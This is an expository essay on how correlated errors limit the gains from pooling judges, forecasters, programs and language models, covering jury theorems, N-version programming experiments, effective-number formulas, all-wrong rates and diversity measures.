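Dietrich and Spiekermann's competence-sensitive theorem is the most realistic of the three, but its premise is easy to misread. Good average competence is not enough for larger groups to do better. In their example, half of all problems are easy, with each voter right 99 percent of the time, and half are hard, with each voter right 49 percent of the time. A single voter is right 74 percent of the time, a group of 101 about 71 percent, and a group of 1,001 about 63 percent. A very large group is right only 50 percent of the time, because it gets every easy problem right and every hard one wrong.

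Dietrich and Spiekermann paraphrase their premise as the claim that voters are more likely to face a problem on which they are competent than one on which they are not. Tilley (2014), in *N Angry Men*, a doctoral thesis in logic, objects that the real premise is much stricter. Suppose voters are always right on 99 percent of problems and right 49 percent of the time on the remaining 1 percent. These excellent voters fail the premise because their competence is 49 percent more often than it is 51 percent. They would satisfy it if their competence on the hard problems dropped from 49 percent to 0. Tilley concludes that the theorem has little value because it excludes good voters and admits worse ones.

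The first half of the objection is correct, and anyone who uses the theorem should ignore the paraphrase, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In Tilley's example, a single voter is right 99.49 percent of the time, while a very large group is right only 99 percent of the time because it gets all the hard problems wrong. The theorem would have been false if it had covered these voters. With the worse voters, a group of any size is right 99 percent of the time, so adding members does no harm. The premise concerns whether a larger group does better than a smaller one, and good voters can fail to meet it because they sometimes get hard problems right individually that a larger group gets wrong.

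Tilley also considered two more natural premises and showed that neither is sufficient. The first is that average competence exceeds one half, which is true of the 74 percent voters above. The second is the paraphrase taken literally, that voters are more often competent than not. This is true of voters who are right 60 percent of the time on six problems in ten and 25 percent of the time on the other four. One such voter is right 46 percent of the time overall. A majority of three is right only 45.1 percent of the time, although a very large group would be right 60 percent of the time.

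The rest of the objection is practical. To apply the theorem, one needs to know how competence is distributed over problems, which cannot be worked out from average competence alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend their premise partly by noting that most models of competence use values symmetric around one half, but this modelling convention is not evidence about real voters.

Past records can provide such evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that, for voters whom an observer has no reason to tell apart, one can apply the theorem by knowing only what share of a very large group would be right on each question, without listing common causes. So with a sizeable pool and a set of questions whose answers are now known, one can count the share of members who were right on each question. If 101 members were independent and right 62 percent of the time, nearly all these shares would be within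 10 points of 62 percent. For the panel with shared evidence, about four fifths of the shares would be near 70 percent and one fifth near 30 percent.

This check tests for dependence even when its cause is unknown, and it also shows whether low shares are rarer than equally high ones. It is reliable only to the extent that past questions resemble future ones. If future questions involve a kind of misleading evidence that no past question did, the record will be too favorable.

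### Opinion leaders

Influence among voters can do as much damage as a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Boland, Proschan and Tong, published in 1989, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise decides independently. If everyone's own judgment is right with probability p, and the probability of copying is r, then a follower is right with probability (1 − r) × p when the leader is wrong. A very large group can outvote a mistaken leader only if this is above one half, or equivalently if

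r < 1 − 1/(2p)

With p = 0.7 the threshold is about 0.286. If followers copy the leader 28 percent of the time, they are right 50.4 percent of the time when the leader is wrong, and the majority vote of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. If they copy 29 percent of the time, they are right only 49.7 percent of the time when the leader is wrong, and the majority vote of a large enough group is right only when the leader is, which is 70 percent of the time.

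The sudden drop in accuracy from 100 to 70 percent occurs only in enormous groups. In a group of 101, the majority is right over 99.9 percent of the time with no copying, about 85 percent with 28 percent copying, and about 83 percent with 29 percent copying. In groups of ordinary size, accuracy falls gradually as copying increases, and the loss is already large well before the threshold.

### Different interpretations of the same facts

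Members who look at different aspects of a problem are not necessarily independent, as Lu Hong and Scott Page showed in 2009. They distinguished two kinds of signal. *Generated* signals are produced separately for each person by a process in the world, like the readings of two thermometers. *Interpreted* signals are produced by people applying different models to the same facts.

Suppose two bankers predict whether borrowers will repay. Forty percent of borrowers have a high income, and forty percent have low debts, independently of their income. Borrowers repay if they have a high income, low debts or both. The first banker looks only at income and approves everyone with a high income, while the second looks only at debts and approves everyone with low debts.

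| Borrower | Share | Repays | First banker | Second banker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debts | 16% | yes | right | right |
| High income, high debts | 24% | yes | right | wrong |
| Low income, low debts | 24% | yes | wrong | right |
| Low income, high debts | 36% | no | right | right |

Each banker is right 76 percent of the time, and they are never wrong about the same borrower. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong about 5.8 percent of the time. Across all borrowers, their predictions are independent, because income and debts are independent. Among borrowers who repay, the predictions are not independent, because whenever one banker wrongly refuses, the other is right. Condorcet's premise fails here too, but this helps the pool, because the bankers are never wrong together.

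This doesn't make interpreted signals safe, because the outcome depends on how the facts combine. Two bankers who apply different theories of income to the same payslip would tend to err together. Even if we know that members think differently, we can't infer the size or sign of the correlation between their errors without measuring it on real cases.

### Unequal competence

All three theorems above assume equally competent voters. When competence varies, adding voters can make a majority less accurate even if they are independent. Suppose an expert is right 90 percent of the time and two colleagues are each right 60 percent of the time. If the three are independent, their majority is right with probability 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 79.2 percent, where 0.84 is the chance that at least one colleague is right and 0.36 is the chance that both are. For the group to match the expert, each colleague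 would have to be right at least 75 percent of the time. In general, each colleague's odds of being right must be at least the square root of the expert's odds. The expert's odds here are 9 to 1, so each colleague's must be at least 3 to 1.

The average member of this group is right 70 percent of the time, and the majority is right more often. Tilley proved that the majority of any odd group of independent voters is more likely to be right than a randomly chosen member, provided that each voter is right at least half the time but never certain to be right, and at least one is right more than half the time. The majority may still be less accurate than the best member.

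Unequal competence can stop a majority's accuracy from rising steadily as the group grows, but it is less likely to stop that accuracy from approaching 100 percent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, independent voters need only be competent on average. If half are right 90 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent of the time, the average is 55 percent, and the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. But if average competence falls towards one half too quickly as the group grows, the majority may become no better than a coin toss. *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?* (Berend and Paroush, 1998) gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for accuracy to approach 100 percent, though still for independent voters.

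### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers have tested independence more directly than political theorists could. In *N-version programming*, proposed in 1978, several teams write separate programs for the same task, and the system adopts the majority's output. The idea came from hardware, where engineers install spare components because parts wear out more or less independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this independence doesn't immediately carry over to software, whose faults are design mistakes. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest has returned because language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions.

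Knight and Leveson published the classic experiment in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine the same specification for a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

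Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 in all were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were far worse than this average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, where chance would have produced less than one shared failure. The same Irvine program shared 325 failures with a second Virginia program, where chance would have produced about two. If an engineer had combined these three programs by majority vote, the vote would have failed on at least 325 inputs, no better than the first Virginia program alone. With independent programs that had the same failure rates, the vote would have failed on about three.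 This trio is an extreme case, but the students at the two universities had never met, and nothing about how they worked would have warned the engineer against combining their programs.

The shared failures had ordinary causes. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places.

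The experiment was limited to one problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines. Most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees, although the most experienced one also made mistakes that others shared. Supporters of the method objected to the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson claimed only that voting among programs can be much less reliable than calculations assuming independence suggest, not that it is useless.

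For the most critical systems, more testing cannot easily show whether programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, independence implies that they fail together once in 10 billion, and checking that would take tens of billions of runs. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability such systems need, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to substitute for experiments.

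### Why separate work does not make failures independent

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already given a mathematical reason to expect this result. They define the difficulty of an input as the probability that a program fails on it, when the program is drawn at random from all those that separate teams might write. Two teams that work separately fail independently on any given input, so the probability that both fail is the square of its difficulty. Averaged over all inputs,

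probability that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The other term is a variance, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. So whenever difficulty varies, separately written programs fail together more often than independent ones would, even if their programmers never copied each other or used the same textbook.

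Suppose 99 percent of inputs never cause a failure, and on the remaining 1 percent each program fails with probability 10 percent, independently of the others. A single program then fails on 10 inputs in 10,000. Two programs fail together on 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent across all inputs. A majority of three programs fails on 2.8 in 10,000, so voting cuts the failure rate by a factor of less than four. With full independence, it would cut the rate by a factor of more than 300.

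This has the same structure as the jury with shared evidence, with the input in place of the evidence. But even on the hard inputs, each program is right 90 percent of the time, so adding programs still helps, and a majority of five fails on about 0.9 inputs in 10,000. If most programs failed on some inputs, as most jurors do when the evidence is misleading, adding programs would make the majority more likely to fail on those inputs.

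The formula assumes that both teams find the same inputs hard. If the teams use methods that fail on different inputs, the average product of the two difficulties can be smaller than independence would give, as with the two bankers. Knight and Leveson doubt that teams will differ in this way by chance. They note that hardware designers study how their components could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, and they suggest that software may need an equivalent.

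## Converting error correlation into an effective number of predictors

Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together about ten times as often as independent programs would have, but that ratio isn't enough to work out how many independent programs they were equivalent to. When a pool averages predictions of a quantity, a short formula gives the equivalent number. Votes need a different calculation. For large pools, neither calculation is reliable without a direct count of the cases that every member gets wrong.

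### The variance of a mean

Suppose n members have unbiased errors, each with variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The error of their mean is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of a sum is the sum of every member's variance plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r × s², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

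variance of the mean's error = [n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²] / n² = s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

If r is positive, one can think of each member's error as the sum of a shared part, with variance r × s², and an individual part, with variance (1 − r) × s². Averaging n members divides the variance of the individual part by n and leaves the shared part unchanged.

With ten members and r = 0.3, the variance of the mean's error is 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 times that of a single member. Ten independent members would have brought it down to 0.1. A pool of m independent members has 1/m times the variance of one, so these ten are worth 1/0.37, or 2.7, independent ones. In general,

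effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 3.33 when r = 0.3. The table shows how soon that limit takes hold.

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.57 | 2.27 | 1.47 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.26 | 2.70 | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.17 | 3.26 | 1.66 | 1.11 |
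| Limit | none | 10 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.11 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived the effective number by working out how uncertain a person remains after consulting several experts whose errors are correlated, then solving for the number of independent experts who would leave the same uncertainty. Survey statisticians already knew the denominator, 1 + (n − 1) × r, as the design effect, which Leslie Kish used in 1965 to correct for samples drawn in clusters. Ten people from one village tend to resemble each other, so you learn less from interviewing them than from interviewing ten people from ten villages.

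Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, still called it surprising that an additional correlated expert usually adds very little. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit of 1/r for forecasters who give probabilities, when there is no reason to distinguish between them.

If r is negative, the effective number is larger than n. The four temperature forecasters in the table of errors near the start had an average correlation of −1/6, because C's errors opposed those of A and B. The formula makes them equivalent to 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8 independent forecasters, and their average has a squared error of 0.5, compared with 4 for each forecaster alone. Large pools can't benefit much from this. A variance can't be negative, so r can't fall below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for ten members and −0.01 for a hundred.

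### Economists as a test case

In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) applied the formula to the Philadelphia Fed survey that Reia and Fontanari studied, using forecasts from late 1968 to mid-2023. For forecasts one quarter ahead, they estimated r at 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation.

| | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated r (standard error) | 0.80 (0.04) | 0.58 (0.08) |
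| Squared error of five forecasters' mean, relative to one forecaster | 84% | 66% |
| Same, for an unlimited number | 80% | 58% |
| Largest possible effective number | 1.25 | 1.72 |

The survey has had about 40 participants since 1990. By this measure, they are equivalent to fewer than two independent economists when forecasting either inflation or growth. Diebold and colleagues suggest that combining forecasts helps more for inflation because economists use more varied models for it, whereas simple models of growth are hard to beat and most forecasters end up close to them.

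They also showed that the pattern of diminishing returns does not depend on r. Going from k members to k + 1 lowers the variance by s² × (1 − r)/[k(k + 1)]. Dividing this by the gain from adding the second member cancels r and leaves 2/[k(k + 1)]. The eleventh member adds 1.8 percent of what the second added, whatever is being forecast. Correlation changes the size of the total possible gain but not the share of it that a pool of a given size achieves.

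The formula still holds on average when forecasters differ in their variances and in their correlations with each other, as real ones do. Diebold and colleagues proved that it gives exactly the average squared error over all possible groups of a given size, provided that s² is the members' average variance and r is the average covariance divided by that average variance. Particular groups can do better or worse, so the formula describes a typical pool of five, not the best possible five.

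### Three ways to misuse the effective number

The formula covers only the part of the error that scatters. If all the members share a bias b, the expected squared error of their mean is

b² + s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

and no number of members reduces b². Each of the forecasters who ran 3 degrees too warm had an expected squared error of 9 + 16 = 25. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3 apart from the bias, ten together have 9 + 5.9 = 14.9, and an unlimited number have 9 + 4.8 = 13.8. The pool of ten is 1.7 times as good as one forecaster, not 2.7 times.

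Diebold and colleagues multiply the raw errors without subtracting their averages, so their correlation includes the shared bias that the ordinary correlation leaves out. Here the average product of two forecasters' raw errors is 9 + 4.8 = 13.8 and the average squared error is 25, so r is 0.55 instead of 0.3. The effective number of ten forecasters is then 1.7, which agrees with the direct calculation.

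When members have unequal error variances, an effective number above one means that the pool beats its average member, but not necessarily its best. Suppose one member's error variance is 1, another's is 9, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Their covariance is 0.5 × 1 × 3 = 1.5 and their average variance is 5, so the r in the formula should be 1.5/5 = 0.3, not 0.5. The effective number is then 1.54, which gives the correct variance for the mean, 5/1.54 = 3.25, but the better member alone has a variance of 1.

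People also put the wrong correlation into the formula, using the one between estimates instead of the one between errors. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu cite studies that found correlations between experts of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. They conclude that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. But they mean the correlation between the experts' estimates, which can agree because they are all good. They describe a 1978 formula by Hogarth that uses this correlation and looks almost identical to Clemen and Winkler's, but gives the factor by which pooling multiplies the squared correlation between the prediction and the truth.

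The two thermometers from the discussion of conditional independence show the difference. Their readings had a correlation of 0.9, but their errors were uncorrelated. For ten such thermometers, Hogarth's factor is only 10/(1 + 9 × 0.9) = 1.1, because one thermometer already tracks the temperature closely. Averaging ten raises the squared correlation with the temperature only from 0.90 to 0.99, but it cuts the squared error to a tenth. Someone who wants accurate readings and puts 0.9 into the formula would therefore wrongly conclude that nine of the ten thermometers are nearly useless.

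### Votes and a hidden common factor

For majority votes, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a model that analysts of credit risk know well. Imagine an exam on which every question has an ease score U, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each question, every member also draws a private score of its own from the same curve. The member's total is

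√r × U + √(1 − r) × private score

and the member answers wrongly if the total falls below a threshold. The square roots keep the total's standard deviation at 1 and give any two members' totals a correlation of r. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a draw from the bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse operation. To make each member wrong with probability e, the threshold has to be Φ⁻¹(e), which is −0.84 for an error rate of 20 percent.

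Once U is known, the members err independently, each with probability

Φ([Φ⁻¹(e) − √r × U] / √(1 − r))

For e = 20 percent and r = 0.3, this is about 16 percent on a question of average ease (U = 0), 36 percent at U = −1 and 62 percent at U = −2. In a very large crowd the share of wrong votes settles at this probability, so the majority is wrong whenever the probability exceeds one half. That happens when the expression in brackets is positive, or when U is below Φ⁻¹(e)/√r. The very large crowd's error rate is therefore

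Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √r)

In the example, −0.84/0.548 is −1.54, and a standard normal draw falls below −1.54 about 6 percent of the time. This is the same limit as in the competence-sensitive jury theorem, except that difficulty now varies continuously and competence drops below one half in the hardest cases.

Smaller crowds err more often. The majority vote is wrong about 14 percent of the time with three of these members and about 9 percent with eleven. With independent members who have the same individual error rate, it would be wrong 10 and 1 percent of the time, respectively. The next table gives the majority's error rate in an unlimited crowd.

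| Each member's error rate | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 11.7% | 17.3% |
| 40% | 21.2% | 32.2% | 36.0% | 38.9% |

Turkmen and colleagues proved that majority vote is the best possible rule in this model when both answers are equally common and members are equally accurate on each, so no other way of combining the votes can get below these figures. Doing better requires members whose errors overlap less, or information besides the votes.

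The r in this model is the correlation between hidden scores, and it is larger than the correlation computed from a record of right and wrong answers. With e = 20 percent and r = 0.3, two members are both wrong on about 6.6 percent of questions, against 4 percent if their errors were independent. The ordinary correlation between their errors is (0.066 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.16. To estimate r from data, one finds the value that would produce the observed double-fault rate, the rate at which both members are wrong. Statisticians call this estimate the *tetrachoric* correlation.

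The effective-number formula is not a reliable guide to majority votes with either the hidden or the ordinary correlation. In the example, the limit 1/r is 3.3 with the hidden correlation and about 6.1 with the ordinary one, but the unlimited crowd is worth slightly less than five independent voters. Its majority errs 6.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.8 percent for five independent voters with 20 percent error. The formula describes how much the share of wrong votes varies, while the majority's correctness depends only on whether that share passes one half. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that, for members with different error rates, the formula isn't an exact ratio of variances, because the variance of a 0/1 error depends on how often the member is wrong.

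Turkmen and colleagues tested the hidden-factor model on twelve language models. They turned questions from a medical exam into 8,366 true-or-false statements, fitted a hidden correlation to each pair of models, and simulated errors from the fitted model. The hidden correlation averaged 0.55, and was about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same company and 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different ones. The simulation closely matched the real data, including how often a given number of models failed on the same statement. On film reviews, where the models were 91 to 96 percent accurate, the average correlation was 0.90. At that correlation, an unlimited crowd of models that each err 6 percent of the time would still err about 5 percent of the time.

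### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

The hidden-factor model uses data on pairs of members and assumes everything else, and data on pairs can't confirm that assumption. Suppose three members, A, B and C, are each wrong half the time, and any two of them are both wrong a quarter of the time, so that every pair is uncorrelated. Several joint distributions of errors fit these rates. In each row below, the patterns listed are equally likely.

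| Who is wrong | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three; only A; only B; only C | 25% | 25% |
| Any of the eight possible patterns | 50% | 12.5% |
| Nobody; A and B; A and C; B and C | 75% | 0% |

Examining the members one or two at a time reveals no difference between these pools. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the top and bottom rows to prove that no statistic computed from pairs can determine how often all the members are wrong. He acknowledges that mathematicians have long known the underlying fact.

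The exact relation is simple to derive. Adding up the three pairs' double-fault rates counts each case with exactly two wrong members once and each case with three wrong members three times. The majority is wrong once in either kind of case, so

majority's error rate = sum of the three double-fault rates − 2 × all-wrong rate

This explains the inverse order in the table. When the pairwise overlaps are fixed, a pool whose members are all wrong together on more cases has fewer cases where the majority is wrong by two to one. The pool in the top row is therefore the best for a majority vote and the worst for someone who could pick a correct member whenever there was one.

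The same ambiguity arises with competent members, not only with those who are wrong half the time. If three members are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are uncorrelated in pairs, the three double-fault rates add up to 12 percent, and the all-wrong rate can lie anywhere from 0 to 4 percent. The majority's error rate is the sum of the double-fault rates minus twice the all-wrong rate, so it can be anywhere from 4 to 12 percent, compared with 10.4 percent under independence.

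The larger the pool, the more the result depends on the assumed form of the correlation. Suppose every member gets the same 5 percent of questions wrong and errs independently about 16 percent of the time on the rest. Each member is then wrong on 20 percent of questions, and any two are both wrong on 7.4 percent. A hidden-factor model fitted to these figures has an r of about 0.38 and reproduces the 7.4 percent exactly. For ten members, however, it underestimates how often all of them are wrong, predicting about 0.3 percent when the true rate is 5 percent. It also overestimates how often an unlimited crowd's majority is wrong, predicting 8.5 percent when the true rate is again 5 percent.

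### A ceiling set by the all-wrong rate

Many rules for combining answers return an answer that one of the members gave. Majority votes do this, and so does a *router*, a program that decides which member should handle each question. If every member is wrong on a question, such a rule must be wrong too. Its accuracy is therefore at most

1 − all-wrong rate

which is the accuracy of the oracle. Chen's use of this old idea is to compare it with the best member. The most that any such rule can gain over the best member is the rate at which the best member is wrong minus the all-wrong rate. For the four language models that Pappu and colleagues tested on MMLU Pro, the oracle's 91.8 percent implies an all-wrong rate of 8.2 percent, and the best member was wrong on 13.5 percent, so the most anyone could have gained by choosing among the four answers was 5.3 points.

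The ceiling doesn't apply to rules that can produce an answer none of the predictors gave. For example, if the true value is 100, estimates of 90 and 110 are both wrong, but their mean is right. The ceiling also doesn't apply to a language model that reads several flawed solutions and writes its own.

To allow for chance, Chen uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to bound a rate from a count. The lower limit of a 95 percent interval is the smallest true rate that would produce a count at least as high as the observed one at least 2.5 percent of the time. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), all 67 models that Chen tested were wrong, which gives a lower limit of 3.0 percent. The best single model solved 83.6 percent, so a rule that picks among the models' answers can gain at most 97.0 − 83.6 = 13.4 points. If running the pool costs more than that gain is worth, there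 is no reason to build it. The best model's score is also an estimate from these problems, so a careful user would put a confidence limit on it too.

Chen's results on several tests show how much the all-wrong rate depends on the task, and how wide the intervals are.

| Test | Models | Cases all models got wrong | All-wrong rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
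| Harder mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The last two rows come from the same collection of questions. On the 79 that Chen could compare directly, removing the answer options raised the all-wrong rate from about zero to 12.7 percent. Guessing explains part of this. If eighteen models chose at random among four options, they would all miss a question only about once in 180 times, so some member is nearly always right, perhaps by luck. The oracle gets credit for these lucky guesses, but no real rule can identify them. A low all-wrong rate on a multiple-choice test therefore overstates what pooling could achieve. The free-response figure depends on how strictly the answers are graded. A panel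 of five language models graded them, and the figure falls to 3.8 percent if one judge's approval is enough and rises to 24.1 percent if all five must approve.

Chen also fitted the hidden-factor model to the 67 models' results on the mathematics problems and found an average hidden correlation of 0.78. The fitted model predicts an all-wrong rate of 2.1 percent with a single shared correlation and 2.3 percent with a separate correlation for each pair, both less than half the observed 5.2 percent. In random subsets of the 67 models, the prediction necessarily matched the observed rate for pairs, but fell further below it as the subsets grew. On the programming problems, the prediction with a single correlation was too low by a factor of about three.

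Chen's results are compatible with those of Turkmen and colleagues, although he presents his finding as the opposite of their conclusion. Turkmen and colleagues tested twelve models on true-or-false questions, where even a model that knows nothing is right half the time. Chen's shortfall appears in larger pools and on open-ended problems, where every model can fail on the same question. His estimate of its size is imprecise because it rests on 17 problems, and his interval for the ratio between the observed rate and the single-correlation prediction runs from 1.7 to 3.4.

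Much of an apparent shortfall can come from using the wrong correlation. When Chen used the ordinary correlation between 0/1 errors, 0.53, instead of the hidden correlation, the model predicted a rate of 0.16 percent, which would make the observed rate look 32 times too high. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of his analysis.

Practical rules also fall far short of the ceiling. On an easier mix of tests with 15 models, the best model scored 92.3 percent and the oracle 96.7 percent. Chen tried four routers, and the most successful recovered about 9 percent of that gap, with an interval that includes zero. One router, a language model given descriptions of the other models' strengths, sent every question to the best model.

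### Measuring a pool

One table with a row for each case and a column for each member is enough to estimate all of these quantities for a real pool.

1. Collect cases with known answers, of the kind the pool will face, and have every member answer all of them. Use cases that played no part in training or choosing the members. Treat missing answers with care. In his free-response test Chen kept only the 79 of 130 questions that every model had answered, and the models did much worse on the ones he dropped, so the true all-wrong rate is probably higher than 12.7 percent.

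2. Read the cases that every member got wrong. A mistake in the answer key looks exactly like a shared failure. So does a grading program that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. Chen found that his first grading program had misjudged models that gave long answers, one of them by 26 percentage points, and had to regrade everything.

3. For quantities, compute each member's average error, to look for a shared bias. Then compute M, the average squared error over all members, and C, the average product of two members' errors over all pairs, without subtracting the average errors. The expected squared error for the mean of n members is C + (M − C)/n, the correlation to use is C/M, and the effective number is n/[1 + (n − 1) × C/M]. For the four temperature forecasters, M is 4 and C is −0.67, which gives the 0.5 found above. These formulas are for an equal-weighted mean, and unequal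 weights may do better if the members differ a lot.

4. For classifications, count the majority's error rate and the all-wrong rate directly. No model is needed for a pool whose members have all answered the same cases. The hidden correlation is useful for guessing how a larger pool would do, and then it is worth checking first whether the fitted model reproduces the all-wrong rate of the members at hand.

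5. Put an interval around each estimate by drawing cases at random from the table, with replacement, until there are as many as before, and recomputing everything. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval, as in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which did this with 1,000 items for a panel of language models. Draw whole rows, since a difficult case affects many pairs of members at once.

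The number of cases needed depends on the quantity being estimated. For one pair of members with a true error correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.09 with 100 cases and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, the estimate could easily be 0.12 or 0.48, which would put the limit on the effective number at about 8 or 2. With 1,000 cases, the estimated limit would usually fall between 2.8 and 4.1. Averaging over many pairs helps, but the gain is limited because all the pairs share the same cases. Diebold and colleagues had more than 200 quarters of data and dozens of forecasters, and their 95 percent range for the inflation correlation still runs from about 0.42 to 0.74.

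Estimating the all-wrong rate takes more cases because it is rare for every member to be wrong. If this never happens in 300 cases, one can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. Estimating the rate to within about a fifth of its value takes around 100 all-wrong cases, or 2,000 cases in total if the rate is 5 percent. Cases that resemble each other provide less information, for the reason Kish gave about villages, so ten variants of one exam question are less informative than ten separate questions.

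## Choosing a measure of diversity

The error correlation and the all-wrong rate are two of many statistics that can be computed from the table of members' right and wrong answers. Machine-learning researchers have proposed dozens of these statistics as measures of *diversity*, hoping to find one that predicts how much a pool gains by voting. None does so reliably, but several work well for narrower questions.

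### Five measures for a pair of members

Suppose two doctors read the same 1,000 scans. Doctor A misreads 100 of them, and doctor B misreads 50, including 20 that doctor A also misreads.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 870 | 30 |
| A wrong | 80 | 20 |

Five common measures use only these four counts.

- *Disagreement* is the share of cases on which exactly one of the two is right. Here it is (30 + 80)/1,000, or 11 percent.
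- *Double fault* is the share on which both are wrong, here 2 percent.
- The *error correlation* is (870 × 20 − 30 × 80) divided by the square root of 900 × 100 × 950 × 50, the product of the row and column totals. This gives 0.23.
- The *Q statistic*, which the statistician Udny Yule published in 1900, has the same numerator but divides it by 870 × 20 + 30 × 80. This gives 0.76.
- *Kappa* compares the disagreement with what chance would produce. If the doctors erred independently, they would disagree on 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 14 percent of scans. Kappa is 1 − 11/14, or 0.21.

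The next table keeps the doctors' error rates at 10 and 5 percent and changes only the number of scans that both misread.

| Scans both misread | 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 15% | 14% | 11% | 5% |
| Double fault | 0% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Error correlation | −0.08 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Q statistic | −1 | 0 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Kappa | −0.07 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

Q reaches −1 or 1 when one cell of the two-by-two table is empty, whatever the error rates. The correlation can't reach 1 here, because A makes 50 more errors than B. Q is also unstable when members are accurate. If the number of shared errors rises from one to ten out of 1,000 scans, Q rises from −0.70 to 0.41, while the correlation rises only from −0.06 to 0.08.

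Double fault depends on both the members' error rates and the correlation between their errors. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and r is the correlation,

double fault = p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

For the two doctors, double fault is 0.005 + 0.23 × 0.065, or 2 percent. Independent doctors with these error rates would both misread 0.5 percent of scans, and the rate can't exceed 5 percent because B misreads only 5 percent of scans. Dividing double fault by A's error rate gives the share of A's mistakes that B would also make if asked to check A's work. That share is 20 percent here, compared with 5 percent if the doctors erred independently.

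Double fault, the share of cases that two members both get wrong, depends on their accuracy as well as on how much their errors overlap, so a low value doesn't show that the members differ. Two doctors who each misread 14 percent of scans, independently of each other, have a double fault of about 2 percent, and so do two doctors who misread the same 2 percent of scans and no others.

### Measuring a whole pool

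For three or more members, researchers usually compute one of these measures for every pair and average the results. Other measures, such as *coincident failure diversity*, use all the members at once. Coincident failure diversity is an average score over the cases that at least one member gets wrong. The score for each case falls in equal steps from 1 if a single member is wrong to 0 if every member is wrong, so with three members, a case that two of them get wrong scores one half.

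The three voters who each get two of ten items wrong are a useful test, because the majority's error depends only on how their errors overlap.

| | No error shared | Every error shared by exactly two | All errors identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Average double fault | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Average error correlation, and kappa | −0.25 | 0.38 | 1 |
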